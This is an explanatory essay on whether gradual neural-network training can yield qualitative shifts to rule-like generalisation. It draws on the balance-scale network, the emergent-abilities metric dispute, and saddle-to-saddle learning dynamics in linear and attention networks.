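# Whether gradual change in neural-network training can produce a qualitative shift to rule-like generalisation

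## The claim and what would count as a qualitative change

The claim at issue is that gradual change in training can take a neural network that has no rule and leave it behaving as though it had one, and that this is a difference in kind. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts so that the function's outputs come closer to the right answers for a set of examples. This procedure doesn't specify a rule, but trained networks often give correct answers to inputs that weren't in their training examples, and the answers can be so regular that a rule describes them well. Psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s argued over whether such networks could explain how children learn grammar and simple physics, and machine-learning researchers now have much the same argument about language models.

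### A network small enough to follow

Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* describes a small network that McClelland first presented in 1989. The network has to report which side of a beam resting on a pivot will fall, or that the two sides balance. Each side carries one to five equal blocks at one of five distances from the pivot. The correct rule is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the products.

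Each unit in the network holds a number. Twenty input units represent the item. For example, one is 1 if there are three blocks on the left and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if the blocks on the right are at distance five. Two hidden units receive only the block inputs, and two others receive only the distance inputs. All four connect to both output units, L and R. Each of the 48 connections has a weight. A hidden or output unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds the products, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The network's answer is "left falls" if L is above 2/3, "right falls" if L is below 1/3, and "balance" otherwise.

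The weights start at random values between −0.5 and +0.5. With weights this small both outputs sit near 0.5, so the untrained network answers "balance" to almost everything. Training then shows it one item at a time. Suppose the left side should fall, so that the targets are 1 for L and 0 for R, and the outputs are 0.83 and 0.21. The loss is a graded measure of how far off they are. A common choice squares the two gaps and adds them, which gives 0.17² + 0.21², or about 0.073. A procedure known as back-propagation works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

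new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate in this network is 0.02. One pass through the training set makes 1,750 small adjustments, and Schapiro and McClelland examined the network after 5 to 60 passes, or roughly 9,000 to 105,000 adjustments.

Accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, can stay the same while loss falls. Outputs of 0.83 and 0.21 already count as "left falls". If further training moves them to 0.93 and 0.08, the loss on that item drops from 0.073 to about 0.011, but accuracy does not change.

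Accuracy on the training items also doesn't show how the network gets them right, since it might have stored each answer separately. The usual check is a held-out test set. With 625 possible items, a researcher might train the network on 500 and measure its accuracy only on the other 125. McClelland's network trained on all 625, so its accuracy alone could not show that it had found a rule, though a network with 48 weights has little capacity to store 625 separate answers.

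### Two starting points and three things that grow

The claim comes in two forms, which differ in where the network begins. In the random-to-rule form, it begins with a random mapping, so its answers depend on its starting weights and carry no information about the task. Accuracy is poor on both training and held-out items, and training has to raise both. In the rote-to-rule form, the network has already fitted its training examples with a rote mapping, a set of stored answers that don't help with new inputs. Training accuracy is high, but held-out accuracy is near chance and climbs only later. Researchers call this grokking when the climb is late and steep. Rote-to-rule is more surprising because the training answers are already right and little loss remains, so something other than the need to fit the training examples has to favour the rule.

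High held-out accuracy is necessary for rule-like generalisation but may not be enough. Bates and Elman (2002), in *Connectionism and the Study of Change*, note that even the simplest networks extend their answers to new inputs according to how closely those inputs resemble the training examples. A held-out balance-scale problem with four blocks against two at equal distances has many near neighbours in the training set, all with the same answer, so the network can get it right by resemblance alone. Three blocks at distance three against two blocks at distance five is a better test, because the products of blocks and distance are close (9 and 10). A network that has learned the rule should do about as well on such problems as on the easy ones.

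What grows gradually also varies between studies. It may be the number of training steps, the number of examples or the size of the network. In *From rote learning to system building*, Plunkett and Marchman simulated a network that learned English past tenses, and attributed its shift from rote to systematic treatment of verbs to gradual growth in the training set. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to computer science, takes up the definition that Jason Wei and colleagues applied to large language models in 2022, that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". Wei and colleagues measured scale by computation, number of weights and amount of training data together.

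Comparing one network across training steps is different from comparing networks of different sizes. During training, a network's weights change only slightly from one step to the next, whereas models of different sizes are separate networks, each with its own training run. A sharp difference between a small model and a large one therefore does not show that anything changed sharply inside either of them during training.

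### What "qualitative" can mean

A network that used to answer "balance" to everything and now gets unseen items right, including close calls, has changed qualitatively in its behaviour, however long the change took. The evidence for such a change is held-out accuracy, broken down by type of item and repeated over several seeds, the random starting points of training runs. Much of the work on language models instead defines emergence by speed alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, describes emergence as a sudden improvement when a factor such as training-set size or the number of weights increases, and acknowledges that critics have faulted this definition as sensitive to how performance is measured. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that defining emergence by the shape of a curve ignores the mechanisms inside the network and wrongly implies that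 an ability that develops smoothly cannot be emergent.

That objection points to another meaning, a change in the computation that produces the answers. A table of stored answers and a comparison of two products can agree on every training item and still be different computations. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, tie emergence to this kind of change. They hold that a system has a new higher-level property when a few effective variables can stand in for its many-part mechanism. In the balance network, an observer could then predict the answers from a single number, the difference between the two products, without consulting the 48 weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Krakauer and colleagues consider jumps on benchmarks insufficient and want evidence of an internal mechanism for each supposedly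 emergent ability. In practice, a researcher would have to find a circuit, meaning a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation, show that disabling it destroys the rule-like answers, and show that it was missing or weak earlier in training. This requires much more evidence than an accuracy curve and, according to the survey, challenges most existing work on language models.

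Finally, a change can be discontinuous in the mathematician's sense. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, use the idea of a bifurcation, a qualitative change in a system's resting behaviour caused by gradual change in a control parameter. Their example is a quantity X that settles at a value depending on a parameter W. Over part of the range of W, X has two stable resting values, one on a low branch and one on a high branch. If W rises slowly, X changes gradually along the low branch until that branch ends, and a tiny further increase in W then makes X jump to the high branch.

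Charles Brainerd objected in 1978 that nobody could tell such a jump from a very fast acceleration. Raijmakers and Molenaar answer that bifurcations leave other traces. One is hysteresis, in which X jumps up at one value of W as W rises but drops back at a lower value as W falls. Psychologists have looked for these traces in children's answers to balance-scale problems.

In a network like the one above, the outputs are smooth functions of the weights, and each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the outputs cannot jump from one step to the next. Three other things could still be discontinuous. First, the categorical answer that an experimenter reads off the outputs flips at a threshold. Second, the solution that training converges to could change abruptly as, say, the amount of data passes a critical value. Third, a curve that is merely steep in a small network could grow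 steeper without limit as network size increases, which is what a physicist would require of a phase transition. Zhao's (2026) monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise treats apparent jumps that come from the choice of metric separately from sharpening with system size. A steep curve from one network is not enough to establish either a critical value or a phase transition.

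### The positions at the outset

Schapiro and McClelland belong to the connectionist tradition, which explains thinking by networks of simple units. They argue that small changes in weights lead to small changes in the units' activity, and that rule-like behaviour emerges as these accumulate, so an apparent switch of rule need not involve any discrete event. They grant that a network can imitate a rule to any degree of accuracy, so they compare the two views by looking at the period of transition rather than at finished performance. If the change is continuous, a learner partway through should show partial sensitivity to distance, answering correctly when the difference is large and wrongly when it is small, whereas a learner who acquires a discrete rule should either take distance into account or ignore it. They allow that some people use explicit rules some of the time, and that a few children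 made larger leaps than their model typically did.

Bates and Elman, who are also connectionists, use the stronger term "qualitative shift" for the result when a network finds a solution that was scattered in pieces across its data and extends it through the whole system. In the same chapter, they describe learning as gradual, with no single moment at which it occurs. These descriptions conflict only if a qualitative change has to be discontinuous.

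Shultz, a developmental psychologist who also builds neural networks, argues in *Developmental Transitions* that adjusting weights is a quantitative change inside a fixed structure, and that qualitative change requires new units. His argument starts from a puzzle the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed in 1980. If learning means testing hypotheses, a learner must already be able to represent every hypothesis it tests. To learn the concept "red square", it must already have "red", "square" and a way to conjoin them, so it never learns anything genuinely new. Shultz thinks a network with a fixed layout has the same problem, because the layout determines in advance which functions its weights can produce.

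The standard illustration is exclusive-or, "red or square but not both". Take a network with no hidden units that responds when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, where x₁ is 1 for red things and x₂ is 1 for square things. It must not respond when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must respond to each input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed t. But then their sum also exceeds t, so the network wrongly responds to red squares, and no amount of training can fix this. Shultz's remedy is an algorithm called cascade-correlation. When the error stops falling, it trains a pool of candidate units, installs the one whose activity best tracks the remaining error, freezes that unit's incoming weights and resumes training. The enlarged network can represent relationships that it could not represent before. Shultz calls this growth "development" and weight change "learning".

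Shultz considers why a network should not simply start with plenty of hidden units, and answers that oversized networks memorise their training patterns and generalise poorly. This answer now looks weak, because very large networks often do well beyond their training sample. That is now a standard finding, and Zhao treats the reason for it as one of the central questions of the theory. Shultz also considers the suggestion that a spare unit with small random weights, which training gradually brings into use, is as good as a new one. He answers that such a unit was already part of the network's power, because it was sending activity and contributing to the error calculation all along.

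Fodor always allowed that a system could become more powerful if something added resources to it, so a network that adds units is consistent with his view. Raijmakers and Molenaar propose instead that a bifurcation can produce qualitatively new behaviour while the resources stay the same. In a model of nerve growth that they reproduce, average activity rises abruptly as the connections strengthen gradually. This shows that such a shift is possible in a network, but not that training to reduce a loss will produce one, since the connections in that model grow in response to the neurons' own activity.

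Much of this disagreement is about what the word "qualitative" means. Exclusive-or shows what a layout can represent with the best possible weights, whereas the claim about gradual training is about how a given network's computation changes over time. A network with enough hidden units for exclusive-or still fails at it with random weights and may succeed after training. Shultz accepts that networks with a fixed layout can produce nonlinear changes in performance, and he describes a simulation in which the weights on the distance inputs had begun to spread out while the network's answers still did not depend on distance. He declines to call any of this qualitative because he takes the structure to be the wiring. Bates and Elman count the weights as part of the structure, so for them learning is structural change by definition, and no experiment will settle which definition is right.

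Experiments can settle more of the disagreement with the linguist and psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson describe the rules proposed by Pinker and his collaborators as discrete, categorical and symbolic. On this account, the English past-tense rule adds the regular ending to any verb stem, whatever the verb means or sounds like, while a separate memory supplies exceptions such as "went". McClelland and Patterson oppose this view, and Pinker's own version is milder. He uses "rule" as shorthand for a general operation that joins a suffix to any verb, and he accepts that speakers may store some regular forms as well. Still, the two sides make opposite predictions. Pinker's camp expects children to acquire the rule suddenly and apply it uniformly. It also expects that brain damage can remove the rule but spare the exceptions,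 or the reverse. Connectionists expect gradual acquisition, sensitivity to sound and meaning, and a single mechanism for regular and irregular verbs.

Suddenness is the weakest of these tests. Networks of this type are nonlinear, and Bates and Elman point out that they can mimic sudden moments of insight, so a steep learning curve is compatible with either view. Uniformity is more informative, and researchers can measure it with held-out items that resemble nothing in the training set. Separability is more informative still, and it is far easier to test in a network than in a person, because a researcher can disable chosen weights and check whether the network gets regular items wrong but still gets memorised ones right. If the two can be separated this way in a network that began with random weights and no rule in its design, small adjustments would have built something close to the separate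 object that Pinker had in mind.

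## How small weight changes produce all-or-nothing answers

The simplest way to get a sharp answer from a gradual change is to apply a threshold to a weighted sum. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the same weight w on both. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum is 0 with neither input on, w with one on and 2w with both on. If w is at most 0.5, the sum never exceeds 1, so the unit always outputs 0. If w is above 0.5 but no greater than 1, the sum exceeds 1 only when both inputs are on, so the unit computes AND. If w is above 1, one input is enough, so the unit computes OR.

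If w rises from 0.3 to 1.2 in 900 steps of 0.001, the unit's answers change at only two of them.

With more inputs, one such step can change the output for many input patterns at once. Suppose the unit has twenty inputs, all with weight w. At w = 0.1 it outputs 1 when at least eleven inputs are on, and at w = 0.101 ten are enough. That step changes the output for all 184,756 patterns with exactly ten inputs on, and training need not have included any of them. This is a small example of rule-like generalisation, but it assumes equal weights. A real network has to bring its weights close to equality first, and while they are uneven the outputs change for only a few patterns at a time.

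Gradient training can't use a hard threshold, because a step function has zero slope almost everywhere and so gives no direction for changing the weights. Networks instead use a graded function, such as 1/(1 + e^(−total)) in the balance-scale network. If the total is the weighted sum minus the threshold, it equals 2w − 1 when both inputs are on. Then w = 0.49 gives an output of 0.495 and w = 0.51 gives 0.505. The output hardly changes, and the answer flips only because someone applies a cut-off of 0.5. Large weights can make the output itself nearly categorical. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 500 changes the two outputs to 0.00005 and 0.99995.

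### When one score overtakes another

Language models choose among many possible answers, so they need a version of the threshold with more than two outcomes. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the model computes a score z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

If the model always gives its most probable token, its answer changes when a different token's score becomes the highest. The margin is the right token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. With only two tokens, raising the margin from −0.1 to +0.1 changes the answer from wrong to right, but raises the right token's probability only from 0.475 to 0.525. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, falls only from 0.74 to 0.64.

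With more than two options, the probability of the right option no longer determines whether the model answers correctly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-way question on which the right option has probability 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, but incorrectly if one of them holds all of it. A wrong answer can therefore become right when probability shifts among the wrong options, even if the probability of the right option does not change.

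### How scoring adds sharpness

Researchers often score an answer as correct only if every token is correct. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰, whereas the expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

| Accuracy per token | All ten right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
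| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The first 30 points of improvement per token barely change the middle column, and the next 15 raise it by about 50 points. The curve is steep but still smooth. It looks more like a jump when the test is small, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a perfect answer will usually score exactly zero on 100 questions. The extra steepness also depends on errors being independent. If a model's errors all fell in the same answers, 0.80 per token would give 0.80 for whole answers as well.

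### The dispute over metrics

These two effects are central to an argument about language models that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of cases in which small models performed at chance and large ones did much better. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

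Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that exact-match scoring can make compounding small gains look like emergence. On six tasks, they found that loss improved as small models grew, while accuracy stayed near chance. They nevertheless called the scoring explanation "at best an incomplete explanation", because abilities also appeared abruptly on classification tasks, which don't require a long string of correct tokens. They also found no fixed size at which an ability must appear. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-weight PaLM model beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not.

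Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They proposed that the loss per token falls smoothly as models get larger, and that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric, with small test sets making it look sharper. They tested this in three ways.

First, they gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions and scored the same outputs by accuracy and by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. As the models grew, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, while token edit distance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from the p¹⁰ calculation. The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker than the rest, because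 outsiders could query only four sizes of GPT-3 at the time. None was between 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, so the tests left out the 13-billion-weight model, at which Wei and colleagues had placed the first jump in arithmetic.

Second, they examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. Two of those, exact string match and a right-or-wrong grade for multiple choice, accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed cases. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct values of 1 or 0. This also addresses the point about classification tasks, because a multiple-choice grade is itself a threshold.

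Third, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. As small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures got larger, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply. This shows that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. They say explicitly that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

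### Where the argument stands

The proposed remedy, a continuous metric, turned out to be less reliable than it first looked. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, to compare checkpoints saved during training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. This is a bend in the curve rather than a jump, but right-or-wrong scoring cannot be the cause, because the bend also appears in the probability and the Brier score, which are continuous.

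In later work, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely models' scores on individual questions correlated with training compute. On one science benchmark, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Using the Brier score made little further difference, and using accuracy lowered the share again. A continuous metric can therefore remove a sudden jump in scores and still leave performance hard to predict, because performance also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

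Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) challenge the metric explanation most directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that succeeded and a cluster that failed. The two clusters remained when they replaced the exact-match threshold with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

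They then took a language model with half a billion weights and randomly reset part of its upper layers 80 times, retraining it each time on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the loss on MMLU again formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). This split is less impressive than it sounds, because the failing runs had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format at all. They scored near 0 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

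These results affect how to interpret a jump in performance between two model sizes. In the addition experiment, the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually see the switch. The clusters still show that the difference between success and failure can be real and not a product of the scoring.

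Recent papers still disagree about whether these jumps reflect genuine reorganisation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks during training in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as evidence that they do. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence in Language Models* (2026) predicts that apparent emergence will become gradual under a continuous score, and states what would refute this. A researcher would fit the model's rising confidence before the jump, predict the scale at which it crosses the threshold, and compare that with the observed jump. A break in the continuous score itself would count against the theory.

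In the monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao argues that the choice of metric or the mixing of easy and hard questions partly explains many reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions. Mixing can hide progress at first and reveal it only later. If accuracy on the easy half of a test falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while accuracy on the hard half rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the average stays at 0.4 throughout and starts to climb only when the easy half stops getting worse. The evidence favours this middle view. Schaeffer and colleagues explained away many of the original examples, but the clusters in the loss are hard to attribute to scoring.

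### How much a threshold explains

A threshold explains why the answer to a single question flips suddenly, but a test score averages over many questions, so it can still rise gradually. Suppose the margin on every question rises by 0.01 per thousand training steps. If the starting margins are spread evenly from −2 to 0, accuracy climbs steadily over 200,000 steps. If they all lie between −1.05 and −0.95, accuracy stays at zero for 95,000 steps and then reaches 100 per cent over the next 10,000. A steep rise on a varied test therefore requires the questions to cross the threshold at about the same time, as the ten-input patterns did because they shared a weight.

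Even a continuous measure can make gradual change look abrupt. Suppose the natural logarithm of the odds on the right token rises steadily from −10 to +5. The probability is 0.00005 at the start and still only 0.007 a third of the way along, but it reaches 0.5 after two thirds and 0.993 at the end. Plotted as a probability, this looks like a long plateau and a sudden climb, yet the loss falls from 10 to 5 during the apparent plateau. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) find abrupt rises in the probability of the right token during training. A cut-off on the answer cannot be the cause of these rises, but the S-shape of softmax may contribute. This objection does not apply to the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because those are in the loss.

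The long delay in grokking is harder to explain this way. Training and held-out examples pass through the same softmax and scoring, so neither step can account for a gap between the two sets. A threshold can hide slow progress on held-out examples, and graded measures inside networks learning modular addition change while held-out accuracy is flat. But the threshold does not explain why held-out margins lag so far behind training margins, or what keeps moving the weights towards the rule once the network has fitted its training examples.

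A threshold also does not explain a steep fall in the loss itself. In the two-input unit, the threshold makes AND appear once w passes 0.5, but it does not affect how fast training brings w there. If w stayed near 0.01 for 100,000 steps and then rose to 0.6 within a thousand, the loss would drop steeply under any scoring. The explanation would have to come from how the slope of the loss changes as the weights grow.

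## Why layered networks learn in steps

In a network with two layers, a signal passes through two weights, and the slope of the loss for each weight has the other weight as a factor. If both weights start small, both slopes are small and training barely changes either weight. As one weight grows, the slope for the other gets steeper, and the loss can then fall quickly.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for deep linear networks, whose units output the sum of their weighted inputs. A two-layer linear network can compute only what a one-layer network can, because multiplying by two weight matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. It also has no thresholds or S-shaped units, so any steep drop in its loss must come from the training process.

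### The S-curve from two multiplied weights

Take one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by weights a and b. For an input of 1 the output is ab. If the target is s, the loss is (s − ab)²/2, and training with very small steps follows two equations:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is time and τ sets the speed of learning. With τ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 training steps.

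These equations keep a² − b² constant. If both weights start small, that difference stays tiny, so the weights become nearly equal as they grow. Now let u = ab be the strength of the connection from input to output. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). When a = b, the sum a² + b² is 2u, which gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small it grows in proportion to itself, and its growth slows again as it approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at u₀:

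u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The time needed to reach a given u is (τ/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]. A one-layer network has a single weight w, which follows τ dw/dt = s − w. It moves fastest at the start, when the gap is largest, and approaches s without a wait. For s = 1 and τ = 1, the times are:

| Network and starting strength | Half strength reached at | Rise from 10% to 90% takes |
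|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 0.001 | 3.45 | 2.20 |
| Two layers, 0.000001 | 6.91 | 2.20 |
| One layer, either start | 0.69 | 2.20 |

The rise takes equally long in all three cases, and only the wait before it differs. Each thousandfold cut in the starting strength lengthens the wait by 3.45 units, so the rise fills a smaller share of a plot of the whole training run and looks more sudden. In the *Supplementary Information* to a later paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli prove that this share approaches zero as the starting strength does. The individual steps stay small. At a learning rate of 0.001, the rise takes about 2,200 steps, none of which adds more than about 0.0005 to u.

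This step appears in the loss itself, so the choice of metric cannot explain it. With a starting strength of 0.001, the loss is still at 90 per cent of its initial value after 2 units of time, but falls to 25 per cent by 3.45 units and 0.2 per cent by 5.

### Saddle points and the order of learning

If a and b are both zero, both slopes are zero and training cannot start. With s = 1, the loss there is 0.5. If the two weights move away from zero together, so that a = b = x, the loss is (1 − x²)²/2, which at first falls as x grows. If they move in opposite directions, so that a = x and b = −x, the loss is (1 + x²)²/2, which rises. The point a = b = 0 is therefore a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can still fall in some direction. Small random weights start the network near a saddle point, and the plateau lasts until the weights move away from it.

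*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) points out that the one-layer version has no saddle point. Larger linear networks have many, but Saxe and colleagues note that they have no local minima other than the best solution. A network that starts from small random weights can therefore stall for a long time at a poor solution without being trapped there.

A realistic task contains many input-output relationships. Singular value decomposition splits them into independent patterns, each linking a set of inputs to a set of outputs with some strength s. The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights keep the patterns separate. Under these assumptions, each pattern follows its own S-curve. Its early growth rate is proportional to s, so a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

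Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this to explain why children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the simulated version, all four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. With properties coded as 1 or 0, the decomposition gives these strengths, and the formula gives the times for τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.0001:

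| Pattern | Strength | Half strength reached at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.82 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.61 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.61 |

The network first gives all four items the same description, then separates animals from plants, and finally distinguishes the individual items. A one-layer network that starts near zero has no such stages, because every pattern reaches half strength at about time 0.69.

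Learning in stages also produces a temporary error. Whether a salmon can fly depends on three of these patterns. Once fully learned, the first two contribute +0.25 each and the canary-salmon pattern contributes −0.5, so the network's final output is 0, which is correct. But the network learns the negative contribution last, so with the learning times above, its output rises to about 0.43 before falling back. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, which experience could not have taught them directly. They prove that a one-layer network never makes such errors. Because the error follows from learning in stages, it is better evidence for the mechanism than a steep curve alone.

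The data determine the patterns and their order, and the formula predicts only when each one appears. *Position* describes applying the same equations to emergent skills, with ready-made skill functions in place of the inputs. If some skills occur much more often than others in the training data, the model acquires them one after another, the most frequent first. This explains when a network starts to use a skill but not how it builds one, because the skill functions are supplied from the start.

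### Nonlinear networks

In 2013 Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, with units whose output levels off when their total input is very high or low, on 32 items whose properties came from a branching tree. It learned the patterns at close to the times their formula predicted, though they warned that the agreement probably depended on the problem. Later researchers have studied how much of the linear account carries over to nonlinear networks, usually under the name saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which a network leaves one saddle point, improves quickly, and slows again near the next.

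The length of the first plateau is now fairly well understood. When three equal, small weights are multiplied together, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, which is far smaller than either. With two layers, cutting every starting weight from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the plateau from about 4.6 units of time to 6.9. With three layers, the same cut lengthens it from about 100 to about 1,000. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove that the same scaling holds for nonlinear networks with smooth units, and that it depends on how many layers start small rather than on the total number of layers. Their proof requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, which sparse parity tasks lack. They also find that in a network with a single output, several features of the target emerge together from the first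 plateau, so separate steps are not inevitable.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain why a network would add complexity one piece at a time, starting from the fact that a large network contains smaller ones. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, and a second unit is added with all its weights at zero. The slope of the loss is zero for the new unit's outgoing weight because the unit's output is zero, and it is zero for the incoming weights because the outgoing weight is zero. The small network's best solution is therefore a flat point for the larger network, and usually a saddle point. A network that moves from one such point to the next behaves like a network with one unit, then two, then three.

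They identify two reasons why the pieces arrive separately. In linear networks, stronger patterns in the data outgrow weaker ones across all units. In networks whose units multiply more weights together, as attention heads do, small differences between the units' starting weights are enough to make the units learn at different times. The simplest case is a weight v that grows at the rate v². If two such weights start at 0.001 and 0.0005, the larger reaches 1 after 999 units of time, when the smaller is only about 0.001. Under the exponential growth of a two-layer linear network, the smaller would be at 0.5 when the larger reached 1.

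These two explanations make different predictions, and simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham support both. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in a simplified attention model. Adding units had little effect on the linear networks but shortened the plateaus in the attention model. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks. But their analysis of how training moves between saddle points covers only two-layer networks, and they rely on simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones.

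### Attention

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with keys computed from earlier tokens, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. The query weights multiply the key weights, and another set of weights multiplies the result, so even a single layer of attention contains the kind of product that causes plateaus.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, trained models on sequences of 31 pairs of x and y related by a linear formula, followed by a new x for which the model had to predict y. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen formula, so rote answers were little help and the model needed a general procedure for working out the formula from the examples. The researchers removed softmax from the attention layer to make it easier to analyse. When they merged the query and key weights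 into one matrix, the model was mathematically equivalent to a two-layer linear network, and its loss stayed flat and then fell once. When they kept the weights separate, as real transformers do, and gave x four components, the loss fell in four steps. On each plateau the model was performing linear regression using only the directions in which x varied most, and each drop added one more direction.

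Both versions learn approximately the same procedure, ordinary linear regression. One learns it in a single jump and the other in four steps, so the suddenness depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on the rule. The same single and multiple drops in loss appeared when softmax was restored.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found that a more standard transformer learned in stages. In their sequences, the next token depended on the previous twelve positions, divided into three groups of unequal importance. All three attention heads first focused on the most important group. One head then moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head focused on a different group. A simplified version of the model, trained with equally important groups, learned one group first and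 then the other two together. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages, so a network with too few examples can stop at a simpler regularity than the true one.

The theory of attention is still far from explaining the models people use. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) traces several stages of attention training from one saddle to the next, and shows that in its model the query and key weights stay near zero throughout the first stage while other weights become organised. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that such explanations for transformers have needed strong assumptions, including starting weights close to zero. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that the connection between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and specialised attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully established. Steps in a large model's loss are consistent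 with saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but they could have other causes.

### Where the mechanism breaks

Training never leaves the plateau if the weights start at exactly zero. In the two-weight network, the same happens if the weights start exactly equal in size and opposite in sign, because training shrinks both towards zero. Two units that start with identical weights receive identical adjustments, so they remain copies of each other throughout training. When Yüksel and colleagues started all their attention heads with identical weights, the model learned the most important pattern and never progressed to the others. Random starting weights normally prevent this.

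Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the randomness from training on a few examples at a time does not fundamentally change the stepwise pattern in deep linear networks, though it might be expected to move a network off its plateaus and blur the steps.

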